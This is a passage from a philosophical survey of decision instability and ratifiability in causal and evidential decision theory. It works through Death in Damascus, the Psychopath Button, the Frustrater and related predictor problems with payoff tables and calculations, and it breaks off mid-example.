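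Nash's theorem doesn't apply here either, because it assumes that each player responds to the chances in the others' mixed choices. If the Demon is part of nature, someone has to specify how he treats an agent who randomises. If he punishes randomising or can foresee its result, she may have no option that passes the ex post test.

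## Problems in which no option passes the ex post test

In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper turned an old story into a decision problem. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) quotes Gibbard and Harper's version, in which Death works from an appointment book based on highly reliable predictions made weeks earlier. A person dies only if he is in the city that the book names.

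Suppose an agent who knows all this has to choose a city. Her utility is 10 if she survives and 0 if she dies, and the journey to Aleppo lowers her utility by 1.

| | Prediction: Damascus | Prediction: Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

If the predictions are never wrong and she chooses Damascus, she is certain that the book lists Damascus. Staying then scores 0 and going to Aleppo scores 9, so Damascus fails the ex post test. If she chooses Aleppo, going scores −1 and staying scores 10, so Aleppo fails too. Both options can also fail when the book is imperfect. If its accuracy is r, then after she chooses Damascus, staying scores 10(1 − r) and going scores 10r − 1, so Damascus fails whenever r is above 0.55. Aleppo fails against any predictor more accurate than chance.

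An evidential decision theorist stays in Damascus. If she is going to die either way, she may as well save the cost of the journey. A causal decision theorist who uses her prior probabilities stays if she starts out less than 55% confident that the book says Damascus, and goes if she starts out more confident.

### Why the game and the state of belief differ

If the predictor is a Demon who gets 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong, the problem becomes a game whose only equilibrium is mixed. The Demon will randomise only if she is equally likely to be in either city, so she chooses each with probability 0.5. She will randomise only if staying and going are worth the same to her. If p is the probability that he predicts Damascus, staying is worth 10(1 − p) and going is worth 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1. These are equal when p is 0.55, which makes each option worth 4.5.

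Now suppose that the predictor is perfect and nobody randomises, but the agent is unsure what she will do. Let x be her probability that she will stay. Since the book is always right, x is also her probability that it lists Damascus. The options tie when x is 0.55, so she is 55% confident that she will stay, whereas in the game her chance of staying was 50%.

In the game between the agent and the Demon, each player's mix has to keep the other indifferent. In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) describes an interpretation he attributes to Aumann, in which each player's mix is the other player's opinion about what that player will do. The 50% is then the Demon's opinion about the agent, and the 55% is her opinion about him. In the state of belief, both opinions are hers and they have to match. With a predictor who is right 90% of the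 time about each choice, they would differ slightly, because she would have to be 56.25% confident that she will stay to be 55% confident that he predicted it.

She also dies more often against the perfect predictor than in the game. In the game, her choice and the prediction are independent, so she survives half the time. Against the predictor she never survives, even though staying and going each score 4.5 by the probabilities she has while undecided.

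### The Psychopath Button

Andy Egan's best-known example, from 2007, has the same structure but isn't symmetrical. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he doesn't want to die, and he thinks that hardly anyone but a psychopath would press such a button. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, uses these payoffs:

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul isn't a psychopath |
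|---|---|---|
| Press | −100 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Paul's probability that he is a psychopath is 0.95 given that he presses and 0.05 given that he refrains. Pressing doesn't make anyone a psychopath, so the columns are states.

- After choosing to press, pressing scores 0.95 × (−100) + 0.05 × 10 = −94.5, and refraining scores 0.
- After choosing to refrain, pressing scores 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 10 = 4.5, and refraining scores 0.

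Both options fail the ex post test. An evidential decision theorist refrains, because pressing has an expected utility of −94.5 and refraining has 0. Egan thought that causal decision theory tells Paul to press, because Paul starts out confident that he isn't a psychopath. He took this to refute the theory, and reported that most of the people he asked thought Paul should refrain.

If Paul's overall probability of being a psychopath is 5%, and his conditional probabilities are 95% given that he presses and 5% given that he refrains, he must start out certain that he will refrain. Schwarz similarly points out in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* that if pressing were rational and Paul knew that he was rational, he would expect to press, and then he couldn't be confident that he isn't a psychopath.

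### Should Paul simply refrain?

Someone who requires an option to pass the ex post test can't say that Paul should refrain. This seems like a serious objection to the requirement, and causal decision theorists have tried several ways of explaining away the intuition that he should.

Armendt thinks the intuition that Paul should refrain comes from deliberating a little and then stopping. Paul first favours pressing. He then realises that someone who favours pressing is probably a psychopath, so he favours refraining. If he continued, he would realise that someone who favours refraining probably isn't a psychopath, and pressing would look better again. Armendt sees no reason to stop at the second step. An evidential decision theorist never goes through these steps, though, and for her the expected utility of refraining is 94.5 higher than that of pressing.

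Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, doubts that the intuition is worth much, because people are known to favour the status quo and to be too cautious when they might gain something. His main example is another of Egan's, in which you could shoot a tyrant but may have a brain lesion that both gives people the nerve to shoot and makes them miss. Hitting him is worth 10, missing −30 and not shooting 0. Joyce subtracts 10 from every payoff, so that the tyrant will murder ten people unless you stop him. This leaves the differences between the options unchanged, but some people now feel less comfortable about not shooting.

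Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, suggests that the intuition comes from an aversion to risk. He uses a rule developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. An agent starts with the worst payoff an option could bring and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. If she is risk-averse, the weight is lower than the probability. Solomon's example is the square of the probability. Once Paul has chosen to refrain, he is 95% confident that he isn't a psychopath, so pressing scores

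−100 + 0.95² × 110 ≈ −0.7

Refraining scores 0, so it now passes. This helps the ex post approach, because Paul can refrain and still meet the requirement to pass. But this depends on the payoffs. If a world without psychopaths were worth 20 to him instead of 10, pressing would score about 8.3 and refraining would fail again. People who think Paul shouldn't press would hardly change their minds because of that.

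Ahmed has attacked causal decision theory on many grounds, but in *Smokers and psychos* (2010) he argues that Egan's cases don't refute it if Newcomb's problem doesn't. The two do differ under the ex post test, because someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can stand by that choice afterwards, while Paul can't stand by either of his options once he has chosen it.

In his 2014 book, Ahmed argued that causal theorists are committed to pressing the original button, A. Suppose there is a second button, B, which also kills all psychopaths but costs a small fee, and pressing it is no evidence about whether you are one. If you are confident that you aren't a psychopath, pressing B is better than doing nothing. If you had to press one of the two buttons, A would be better than B, because it does the same thing for free. So pressing A should be better than doing nothing.

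Schwarz answers that the value of pressing A depends on the other options. In his version, pressing A is worth −90 to a psychopath and 10 to anyone else, and only psychopaths press it. When a causal decision theorist chooses between A and B, she expects to press A, concludes that she is a psychopath, and values pressing A at −90. When she chooses between A and doing nothing, she ends up 90% confident that she isn't a psychopath, and values pressing A at 0. Ahmed's chain of comparisons works only if she has the same beliefs in all three choices.

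### Mixed choices

Harper would have the agent in Damascus toss a coin. Suppose the predictor can foresee that she will toss it but not how it will land, and predicts Damascus with a 55% chance. After choosing to toss the coin, she thinks staying, going and tossing are each worth 4.5, so tossing passes the ex post test.

It passes only because of the 55%, and the Demon's payoffs don't explain that figure, because against a fair coin he is right half the time whatever he predicts. Plommer describes a host who follows a different rule in a problem whose payoffs are the same apart from scale. The host bets on one particular option if he foresees that the contestant has given it a chance above 55%, bets on the other if the chance is below 55%, and randomises if it is exactly 55%. Against him, the mix that passes is 55–45 rather than 50–50.

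If the predictor can foresee how the coin will land, no mix passes. An agent who chooses a 50–50 mix then thinks each prediction equally likely, so staying scores 5 and going scores 4. But the mix scores only −0.5, because Death will be in whichever city the coin picks. Averaging 5 and 4 would give the correct score for the mix only if the coin and the prediction were independent.

Plommer illustrates the mistake with a bet. An animal shelter will send you two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are equally likely to be cats or dogs. A friend offers you a $100 bet on Tim's species, but you must bet on "dog" if Tom turns out to be a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog. Either bet alone would be fair, but you are certain to lose this one because brothers belong to the same species.

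Frank Arntzenius proposed that agents in these cases can make a mixed decision without any coin. He wanted to avoid choices that a person can foresee she will regret. For the Psychopath Button, the mix he recommends is to press with a chance of 1/22. Plommer calculates what Paul can expect from it if the action that results is still evidence about him. The chance that he presses and is a psychopath is 19/440, and the chance that he presses and isn't one is 1/440, so the mix is worth

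(19/440) × (−100) + (1/440) × 10 ≈ −4.3

By Paul's own probabilities, pressing for certain and refraining for certain are both worth 0, so he would regret the mix as soon as he chose it.

Even if no fact about Paul's mind could affect how a die lands, using a die might not help. In a 2009 talk, Joyce considers an agent who learns nothing about herself from deciding to randomise. If Paul still thinks he is 5% likely to be a psychopath, pressing scores 4.5, refraining scores 0, and any mix scores something in between, so pressing for certain beats the mix.

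A predictor might also punish randomisers, as Nozick's does. In a version Armendt credits to Paul Weirich, Death learns that the man has randomised, interrupts his other appointments and finds him wherever he is. Armendt adds that we should be careful about solving a problem by giving the agent options that weren't in it.

Joyce also points out that people can renege. If the coin lands on "Aleppo", the agent can still stay in Damascus. Against a predictor who foresaw only the chances, she has no reason either to renege or to keep her word, since both cities still score 4.5. Against one who foresaw the result, she has an excellent reason to renege, because she is now certain that Death is waiting in Aleppo.

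Allowing mixed choices therefore provides an option that passes the ex post test against some predictors but not against others. It also does not settle what someone who cannot randomize should do.

### Deliberating until the options tie

The agent in Skyrms's model of deliberation doesn't randomise, but revises her probabilities in light of the expected utilities until another round of revision would leave them unchanged.

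For the Psychopath Button, let q be Paul's probability that he is a psychopath. Pressing is worth −100q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 110q, which equals the 0 from refraining when q is 1/11. If x is his probability that he will press, then

q = 0.95x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.05 + 0.9x

Setting this equal to 1/11 gives 0.9x = 1/11 − 1/20 = 9/220, so x = 1/22, or about 4.5%.

Joyce gives an example of how an agent might get there. The agent measures utilities from the worst possible payoff, which counts as zero. In each round, she multiplies the probability of each option by the option's utility and divides by the average utility of all her options, weighted by their current probabilities. If Paul starts out 50% likely to press, his probability of pressing falls to about 35%, 28% and 23% in the first three rounds and continues toward 1/22. If he starts below 1/22, he becomes more likely to press.

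Joyce compares an agent who acts on her first calculation to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at her hand. You can learn what you are inclined to do without giving anything up, so you should use all of that information before you act. Once you have used it, he thinks the options tie and you may take either. He accepts this even if nearly everyone who shoots at the tyrant misses.

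Choosing at the tie does not pass the ex post test. Paul uses a probability of 1/11 for both options there, but it rises to 95% as soon as he decides to press and falls to 5% if he decides to refrain. Joyce therefore denies that an option must pass. In the tyrant example, you know that you will regret whatever you do, but you don't yet know whether that regret will be justified. At the tie you are 25% confident that you have the lesion, so you think there is a 25% chance that regretting a shot would be justified and a 75% chance that regretting not shooting would be.

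The 1/11 is an average of 95% and 5%, and the 5% gets 21 times as much weight because Paul will almost certainly refrain. A defender of the ex post test can object that Paul shouldn't judge pressing by an average that mostly reflects how likely he is to be a psychopath if he refrains. Joyce can reply that Paul hasn't decided yet, and that he can't change whether he is a psychopath. But Paul already knows what he would learn by deciding to press, and at the tie the average gives that very little weight.

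Armendt doesn't think a rational agent has to reach the tie. Deliberation takes time, and she may have other things to do. At each moment she should take the option that is best by her current probabilities, so what she should do depends on when she stops deliberating. If she recognises she is heading for a tie, Armendt advises her to "just pick". This is practical advice for the traveller in Damascus, but Paul could follow it and press the button.

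The act probabilities at the tie also depend on which other probabilities the agent holds fixed while she deliberates. In Joyce's 2009 version of the tyrant case, 30% of people have the lesion, and 70% of those with it and 10% of those without it shoot. Hitting is worth 10 and missing −10, so the options tie when she is 50% confident that she has the lesion. If she holds fixed her probabilities of having the lesion given each act, she ends up 60% confident that she will shoot. If she instead holds fixed her probabilities of shooting with and without the lesion, she ends up 40% confident. Joyce leans towards the second method but says he has no principled argument against the first. The figure of 1/22 for Paul was calculated with the first method.

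James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse studied agents that learn by trial and error, estimating the value of each action from past rewards, in environments where the rewards depend on how the agent tends to choose. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), they proved in 2021 that such agents can't converge to a policy that isn't ratifiable and may not reach the best one. A policy here can assign a probability to each action, and it is ratifiable if every action it may take is best given those probabilities. Suppose Death picks his city at random, using the same probabilities as the traveller. If she stays in Damascus 55% of the time, both cities are worth 4.5 on average and her policy is ratifiable. The theorem only describes where learning can end, so the fact that these agents can't settle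 on one-boxing doesn't show that one-boxing is irrational.

### Dilemmas, silence and indecision

Gibbard and Harper thought that the instability in Damascus was a peculiarity of the case, not a fault in their theory. A stronger response is to call the case a dilemma, in which every option is irrational. Schwarz lists this response along with three others: to say that decision theory gives no verdict, so no option is either permitted or forbidden; to say that it is indeterminate which options are permitted; or to find a backup rule for cases where no option passes.

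A defender of the ex post test can accept a dilemma without contradiction, because the test identifies defective options but doesn't guarantee that an option without defects exists. But the traveller must still choose where to be tomorrow. Schwarz wants decision theory to specify how to build an ideal agent, and those instructions should also cover cases in which no option passes.

In most unstable cases, he prefers the view that the agent should stay undecided. On that view, decision theory evaluates states of mind, and her action comes from some process outside her rational control. In *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, Cantwell (2010) similarly defends causal decision theory by treating it as a theory of decision making rather than of acts.

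Ahmed wonders how Paul could be confident that he will refrain when he thinks both options equally good, and whether he would still be acting as an agent. Schwarz compares Paul to someone who has settled on one of two equally appealing stacks of hay and knows which one she will take, although she doesn't prefer it.

Indecision doesn't always help, however. In one of Schwarz's examples, Death foresees outright decisions only 60% of the time but always foresees what undecided people will end up doing. You have a 40% chance of surviving if you decide on a city and no chance if you remain undecided. Surely you should decide, even though the other city will then look better.

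### When the only option that passes is a bad one

In *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, Weirich thinks an agent may sometimes ignore the test even when an option passes it. In Skyrms's shell game, the only shell that passes pays ten cents, but Weirich considers it rational to take the shell that fails and would almost certainly pay $20.

In another example, from Schwarz, you can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs, and the god Dionysos has probably predicted which. If he predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will meet you there and involve you in a mildly unpleasant orgy. If he predicted Homs, he will poison the air in the other two cities. Another god will torture you in Homs whatever Dionysos predicted.

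| | Prediction: Aleppo | Prediction: Damascus | Prediction: Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Homs is the only option that passes the ex post test. After choosing it, you expect poison in the other cities, and −20 is better than −25. After choosing Aleppo or Damascus, you would rather be in the other one. The test therefore requires you to accept torture in Homs rather than choose Aleppo or Damascus, even though the only defect of each is that the other, a very similar option, would have been slightly better.

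You could defend going to Homs with the same argument as for taking both boxes. Dionysos knows how you choose, the gas is already in place, and you can only make the best of it. Schwarz takes this defence seriously but isn't sure it works. Gallow replied that you should go to Aleppo or Damascus, because that choice would give you better news about how much good you were doing. After choosing Aleppo, you would think yourself 9 better off than in Homs, whereas after choosing Homs, you would think yourself only 5 better off than in Aleppo. If the poison were worth −30, the second figure would be 10, and Gallow would recommend Homs.

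This objection counts directly against the ex post approach if passing the test is necessary. If passing is only one consideration, a defender of the approach can follow Schwarz's suggestion and treat "Aleppo or Damascus" as a single, coarser option. After choosing it, you would think each prediction equally likely, so the pair would be worth −0.5 on average, compared with −10 for Homs. The pair passes, and you may then pick either city. But the defender now has to say which options may be grouped together, which the original test did not specify.

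### The Frustrater

Jack Spencer and Ian Wells published another example in 2019, which Solomon restates. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope that contains $40. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, has put a total of $100 in the boxes. If he predicted that she would take one of the boxes, he put all the money in the other. If he predicted that she would take the envelope, he put $50 in each box.

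| | Prediction: A | Prediction: B | Prediction: envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Box B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Envelope | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Spencer and Wells think she should take the envelope. Causal decision theory never recommends this to a risk-neutral agent, because the two boxes contain $100 in total whatever the predictor predicted. Whatever her probabilities are, at least one box therefore has an expected value of $50 or more. Yet people who take a box usually get nothing. If the predictor is right 90% of the time and his errors are evenly divided, they average $7.50.

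No option passes the ex post test here. After taking a box she would prefer the other one, and after taking the envelope she would prefer either box to the envelope.

Solomon replies that people choose the envelope because it is safe. Suppose an agent weights improvements by the square of their probability, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor predicted the envelope and a 25% chance for each box. Box A is then worth 0.75² × 50 + 0.25² × 50 = 31.25 to her, less than the 40 in the envelope. If the predictor is 90% accurate and she deliberates until all three options are worth the same to her, she ends up about 85% confident that she will take the envelope.

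This works less well for the ex post approach than for Solomon's causal theorist. Once she has chosen the envelope, she is 90% confident that each box contains $50, and there is little risk left to avoid. Box A is then worth

0.95² × 50 + 0.05² × 50 = 45.25

The envelope still fails the ex post test. Against a perfect predictor, it fails for every degree of risk aversion, because an agent who takes it can be certain that each box contains $50. Solomon acknowledges that an agent who is sure enough that the predictor predicted "envelope" will prefer a box.

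Spencer later added a choice before the Frustrater problem, between a room where the agent gets $35 and a room where she faces the Frustrater. If she expects to take a box in the second room, she expects to leave with very little, so she takes the $35, although she could have entered the second room and taken the envelope containing $40. Solomon's risk-averse agent avoids this loss if she expects to take the envelope. The ex post test doesn't predict what she would do in the second room, so she can't use it to work out how much that room is worth.

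Ahmed has a similar-looking case in which risk aversion doesn't help. The traveller may toss a coin to choose her city, and Death can foresee neither the toss nor the result. In Solomon's figures, dying is worth −1,000 and surviving 0. If she chooses the coin and thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, all three options score −500, so the coin passes. Choosing either city outright fails. Ahmed thinks she should be willing to pay for the coin, but if it costs her even 1, it scores −501 and no option passes. Solomon finds it plausible that she should be indifferent to a free coin, since it is as likely to take her away from safety as from danger. Such indifference is hard to accept when she is sure that choosing a city herself means death, and the ex post test has the same problem if she must pay for the coin.

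### The seller of boxes

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2021) designed a trade that costs causal decision theorists money. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one of them or neither. The seller has already put $3 into each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and he can't randomise in a way that she can't foresee. His net gains in dollars are:

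| | Prediction: box 1 | Prediction: box 2 | Prediction: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Buy box 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Buy neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She can't have predicted that he would buy both, so his probabilities that she predicted "box 1" and that she predicted "box 2" add up to at most one. He must therefore think that at least one of the boxes is at least 50% likely to contain $3. By the causal formula, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50, so he buys it. But whichever box he buys contains the money only 25% of the time. He pays $1 for a box worth $0.75 on average, so the seller makes an average profit of $0.25.

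In a second version, she offers on the day before the sale to cancel it for $0.20. He expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He has then lost $0.20 for certain, although he could have lost nothing by refusing the offer and not buying a box. Schwarz counts their paper among those suggesting that causal decision theory gives bad advice about sequential choices.

Buying a box fails the ex post test, because after choosing one the buyer expects to lose $0.25 on it, and both alternatives look better. Buying neither also fails, because if he chooses that, each box probably contains $3. So whether the seller makes money from him depends on what further rule he uses to decide. If he deliberates until the boxes tie, he gives up the option of buying neither, picks a box and loses money on average. If he regards the case as a dilemma, he might buy neither, but the test gives him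 no reason to prefer that to buying a box.

### Weirich's rule

Weirich's 1986 paper gives a backup rule that handles all of these cases. It uses post-choice probabilities but doesn't eliminate every option that fails the ex post test. Suppose that after choosing one option, the agent would prefer another. She then supposes that she has chosen the other option, and looks for options that would be at least as good as that one. If a series of such steps leads back to the first option, the objection to it is futile, and she keeps it as a candidate. Otherwise she eliminates it. She then takes the remaining option with the highest evidential score.

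In Damascus, the agent would prefer the other city after choosing either one, so she keeps both as options and stays, because staying is worth 0 and leaving is worth −1. Paul also keeps both options, and he refrains. In the Frustrater's problem, the agent would prefer a box after choosing the envelope, but she would prefer the envelope after choosing that box, so she keeps the envelope as an option and takes it. The seller's customer buys neither box for the same reason. In the problem with Dionysos, the agent may go to either Aleppo or Damascus, since she would prefer the other city after choosing either one. In Newcomb's problem, however, she takes both boxes, because she would prefer both after choosing one and would then have no reason to switch back.

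The rule therefore matches common intuitions about unstable cases and still gives the causal answer to Newcomb's problem. But it gives the wrong answer after a small change to Newcomb's problem, in which the agent may take a token instead of any boxes. The token pays $1,001 if the predictor forecast "both boxes" and nothing otherwise. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty if he forecasts that she will take the token.

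| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes | Prediction: token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Token | 0 | 1,001 | 0 |

With a perfect predictor, no option passes the ex post test. After choosing one box, she would prefer both boxes. After choosing both, she would prefer the token by a dollar. After choosing the token, she would find one box just as good, since each pays nothing. This series returns to one box, so Weirich's rule keeps that option, and its evidential score of 1,000,000 is by far the highest. She now takes one box, although taking both is still at least $1,000 better than taking one in every column.

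## Problems in which several options pass

Sometimes more than one option passes the ex post test, and the agent needs another way to choose, or permission to choose either. Suppose a predictor has forecast her choice, is right 99% of the time about each option, and has left her with these payoffs:

| | Prediction: Up | Prediction: Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 6 | 5 |
| Down | 1 | 9 |

After choosing Up, she scores Up at 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 5 = 5.99 and Down at 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 9 = 1.08, so Up passes. After choosing Down, she scores Down at 8.92 and Up at 5.01, so Down passes too. Both pass against any predictor who is right at least 5/9 of the time.

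If p is the probability that he forecast Up, Up is worth 6p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + p and Down is worth p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 8p. Up is better whenever p is above 4/9. Choosing Up raises p to 99% and choosing Down lowers it to 1%, so she will approve of whichever she chooses.

Weatherson finds four answers to such problems among philosophers who agree that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem:

- Frank Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson compare what each option pays when correctly predicted. Since 9 is more than 6, she should choose Down.
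- Ralph Wedgwood, Dmitri Gallow, Abelard Podgorski and David Barnett in effect compare the sums of the rows. Since 6 + 5 is more than 1 + 9, she should choose Up.
- Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco allow either.
- James Joyce makes the answer depend on how likely she thinks she is to choose each option when she starts deliberating.

### Choosing the best predicted outcome

Under Gustafsson's rule, the agent first discards the options that fail the test. Then, as Schwarz states the second step, she takes the remaining option with the highest expected utility conditional on being chosen. That expected utility is the evidential score, but she applies it only to options that pass the test. In Newcomb's problem she still takes both boxes, because she has already discarded the option of taking only one. In the present table both options pass, so she takes the one that yields 9.

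The problem with this comparison is that it includes money she can't affect. Suppose the predictor adds a bonus of 4 whenever he has forecast Up, whatever she does. The left column becomes 10 and 5. Both options still pass by the same amounts, but she now compares 10 with 9 and switches to Up. The causal theorist's reason for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem seems to apply to the bonus too.

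An example in Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* isolates the effect. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take it alone. Taking the empty box as well makes no difference to what she gets, so both options pass. Under Gustafsson's rule, she should leave the empty box, only because doing so is a sign of the $100. A defender can answer that she loses nothing by following the sign. With this rule, she never takes an option that she will then think worse than another.

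### Comparing improvements

In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow distinguishes two things an agent can learn from her choice: how good her situation already was, and how much the choice improves it. He thinks evidential decision theorists are wrong to count the first, and orthodox causal decision theorists are wrong to ignore the second. On his view, an agent should prefer the option that gives her better news about how much it improves on the alternative.

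For Up, the expected improvement is

Σ P(S | Up) × [u(Up, S) − u(Down, S)]

If the predictor has forecast Up, choosing Up gains her 6 − 1 = 5. If he has forecast Down, it loses her 9 − 5 = 4. With a predictor of accuracy r, the two options have these expected improvements:

- Up: 5r − 4(1 − r) = 9r − 4
- Down: 4r − 5(1 − r) = 9r − 5

Up is ahead by 1 whatever the predictor's accuracy, and the row sums, 11 and 10, also differ by 1. The bonus of 4 for a forecast of Up would cancel out, since she gets it in both rows.

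These improvements are the margins by which the options pass the ex post test. In "Graded Ratifiability", Barnett considers both whether an option passes and how well. Gallow reports that he and Barnett agree about choices between two options. Wedgwood agrees with them too if he measures each payoff against the average of its column. The averages here are 3.5 and 7, so a correctly predicted Up is 2.5 above average and a correctly predicted Down is 2 above, which are half the margins of 5 and 4.

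The row sums give Gallow's answer only if the predictor is equally accurate about both options. In one of his examples, a fairy godmother has left a cake in either Aleppo or Damascus, whichever she predicted you would choose. Cake is worth 10 and no cake is worth 0, so each row adds up to 10. But she is right about 90% of the people who go to Damascus and only 60% of those who go to Aleppo. If you choose Damascus, you expect it to be better than Aleppo by 9 − 1 = 8. If you choose Aleppo, you expect it to be better than Damascus by only 6 − 4 = 2, so Gallow recommends Damascus.

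With three options, comparing them in pairs can lead in a circle. Gallow shows this with boxes that all fail the ex post test, but it can also happen when every option passes. Suppose the predictor is nearly perfect and the payoffs are:

| | Prediction: A | Prediction: B | Prediction: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 10 |

A improves on B by 10 and B improves on A by only 5, so A beats B. Similarly, B beats C by 10 to 6, and C beats A by 10 to 7. As Gallow describes Barnett's theory, the agent should then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Gallow considers such preferences irrational. He ranks the pairwise preferences by strength and drops any that would complete a circle with stronger ones, a method he adapts from a voting system. The preference for C over A is the weakest here, so the agent drops it and chooses A. *Tournament Decision Theory* (Podgorski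 2022) also compares every pair of options and picks a winner from the overall results.

Gallow also applies these comparisons to options that fail. His theory sometimes ranks a failing option above a passing one, as it does in the problem with Dionysos, and he admits that in unusual cases it even favours a dominated option. Someone who thinks an option must pass could still use his margins to choose among the passing options.

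### Should the starting probabilities decide?

In Damascus, deliberation pulls an agent back towards the option she was moving away from, but in the present table it strengthens whatever leaning she starts with. Suppose that the predictor never errs. If she starts out 50% likely to choose Up, then Up is worth 5.5 and Down 5, so she becomes more confident that she will choose Up, which raises Up's expected utility further. If she starts at 40%, Up is worth 5.4 and Down 5.8, and she ends up choosing Down. Harper's proposal, which uses prior probabilities to choose among the options that pass, gives the same results.

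Fusco objects to giving the starting point this role. In her example, you can stay in Hoboken or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that you would go. You start out 75% confident that you will stay, perhaps because you always have. Staying is then worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75, so if you follow Skyrms's model of deliberation, you become more confident that you will stay.

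To reach Secaucus, she would have to pass through states of mind that look worse than her starting one. At her starting probabilities, her two options have an average value of about $6.56, weighted by how likely she is to take each. The average drops to $6 when she is 40% confident of going, then rises to $15 when she is certain of it. Skyrms's agent won't pass through those worse states. Fusco thinks she may, because once she has decided to go, she will correctly think that going is best.

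Gallow gives a related argument. You can raise your probability of going to Damascus just by forming the intention to go, and no rule of rationality forbids this. Once you have formed the intention, causal decision theory permits you to go. It would be strange if each step were permitted but taking both were not. He adds that your starting probabilities may not be evidence of the prediction. If you follow evidential decision theory, you will go to Damascus for the cake, however likely you thought you were to go to Aleppo.

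Podgorski notes that Joyce himself has argued that an agent's initial opinion about what she will do shouldn't be decisive, nor should her evidence for it, because that opinion is up to her while she deliberates. So it is awkward for Joyce to give a slight initial leaning so much influence here. He could say that the agent needs some starting point and that any is acceptable, but then the theory permits either option to anyone who is free to choose where to start.

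### Equilibrium selection in games

If the predictor is a Demon who gets 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong, the table becomes a game:

| | Demon: Up | Demon: Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 6, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 9, 1 |

Both players choosing Up is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Down. Game theorists call the question of which one to expect "equilibrium selection". John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed two criteria for it in their 1988 theory.

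One equilibrium is payoff dominant over another if every player gets more in it. Arntzenius and Gustafsson compare the agent's payoffs, which are 9 when both players choose Down and 6 when both choose Up. This resembles payoff dominance but isn't exactly the same, because the Demon gets 1 either way. If the other player had the same payoffs as the agent, both choosing Down would be payoff dominant.

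Risk dominance compares what the players lose by deviating. In a game with two players and two options each, one multiplies the losses the players would suffer if each left the equilibrium alone:

- Both Up: the agent would lose 6 − 1 = 5 and the Demon 1, and 5 × 1 = 5.
- Both Down: the agent would lose 9 − 5 = 4 and the Demon 1, and 4 × 1 = 4.

The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant, so the agent should choose Up. Her losses of 5 and 4 are the margins in Gallow's comparison. a − c is greater than d − b exactly when a + b is greater than c + d. Up is also her best response if she thinks the two forecasts are equally likely, since it scores 5.5 and Down scores 5.

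The match between risk dominance and Gallow's answer depends on the Demon's payoffs. If the Demon got 2 for correctly predicting Down, the second product would be 4 × 2 = 8, and the equilibrium in which both choose Down would be risk dominant. Gallow's answer would still be Up, because he uses only the agent's payoffs and her probabilities after choosing.

Risk dominance usually matters because a player who can't tell what her opponent will do has a reason to prefer an option that still yields 5 if he does something unexpected. That reason doesn't apply here either. The agent has no such doubt about a nearly perfect predictor, and Gallow's rule would favour Up by the same margin of 1 even if the predictor never erred.

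Game theorists haven't agreed on which criterion to use when the criteria conflict. Harsanyi and Selten originally gave priority to payoff dominance, but Harsanyi later favoured risk dominance instead. Fusco mentions population models in which random shocks make the outcome depend less on the starting point, and which lead to solutions such as risk dominance. These models describe what a population tends to do over many rounds, and an agent who chooses once may have no reason to do the same.

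### May a theory permit both?

Game theorists routinely accept several answers to the same problem. In the game of the two parties, they don't call Ann irrational for going to party B if she expects Bob there, even though party A is better for both. On this view, which Harsanyi rejected, equilibrium selection is a further question about what players are likely to expect of each other.

Ann, however, has an excuse that the agent lacks. Her opinion about Bob comes from what she knows about him, and if he has gone to B, she would be wrong to go to A. The agent's opinion about the forecast comes largely from her own choice. If she chose Down, she would become confident that the predictor had forecast Down, and nothing she knew beforehand prevented her from choosing it.

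Schwarz supports permissiveness in a different way, with a case in which an agent chooses in stages. She can press a first button or not, and then press a second button or not. A predictor who never errs has forecast both choices. If he forecast that she would press only the first button, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. If he made any other forecast, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise.

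At the start, pressing both is the only plan that passes. If she plans to press only the first button, for example, she expects $12 but would get $15 by pressing neither. Now suppose she has pressed the first button. Her remaining problem is:

| | Prediction: both | Prediction: only the first |
|---|---|---|
| Press the second | 10 | 12 |
| Don't press it | 0 | 12 |

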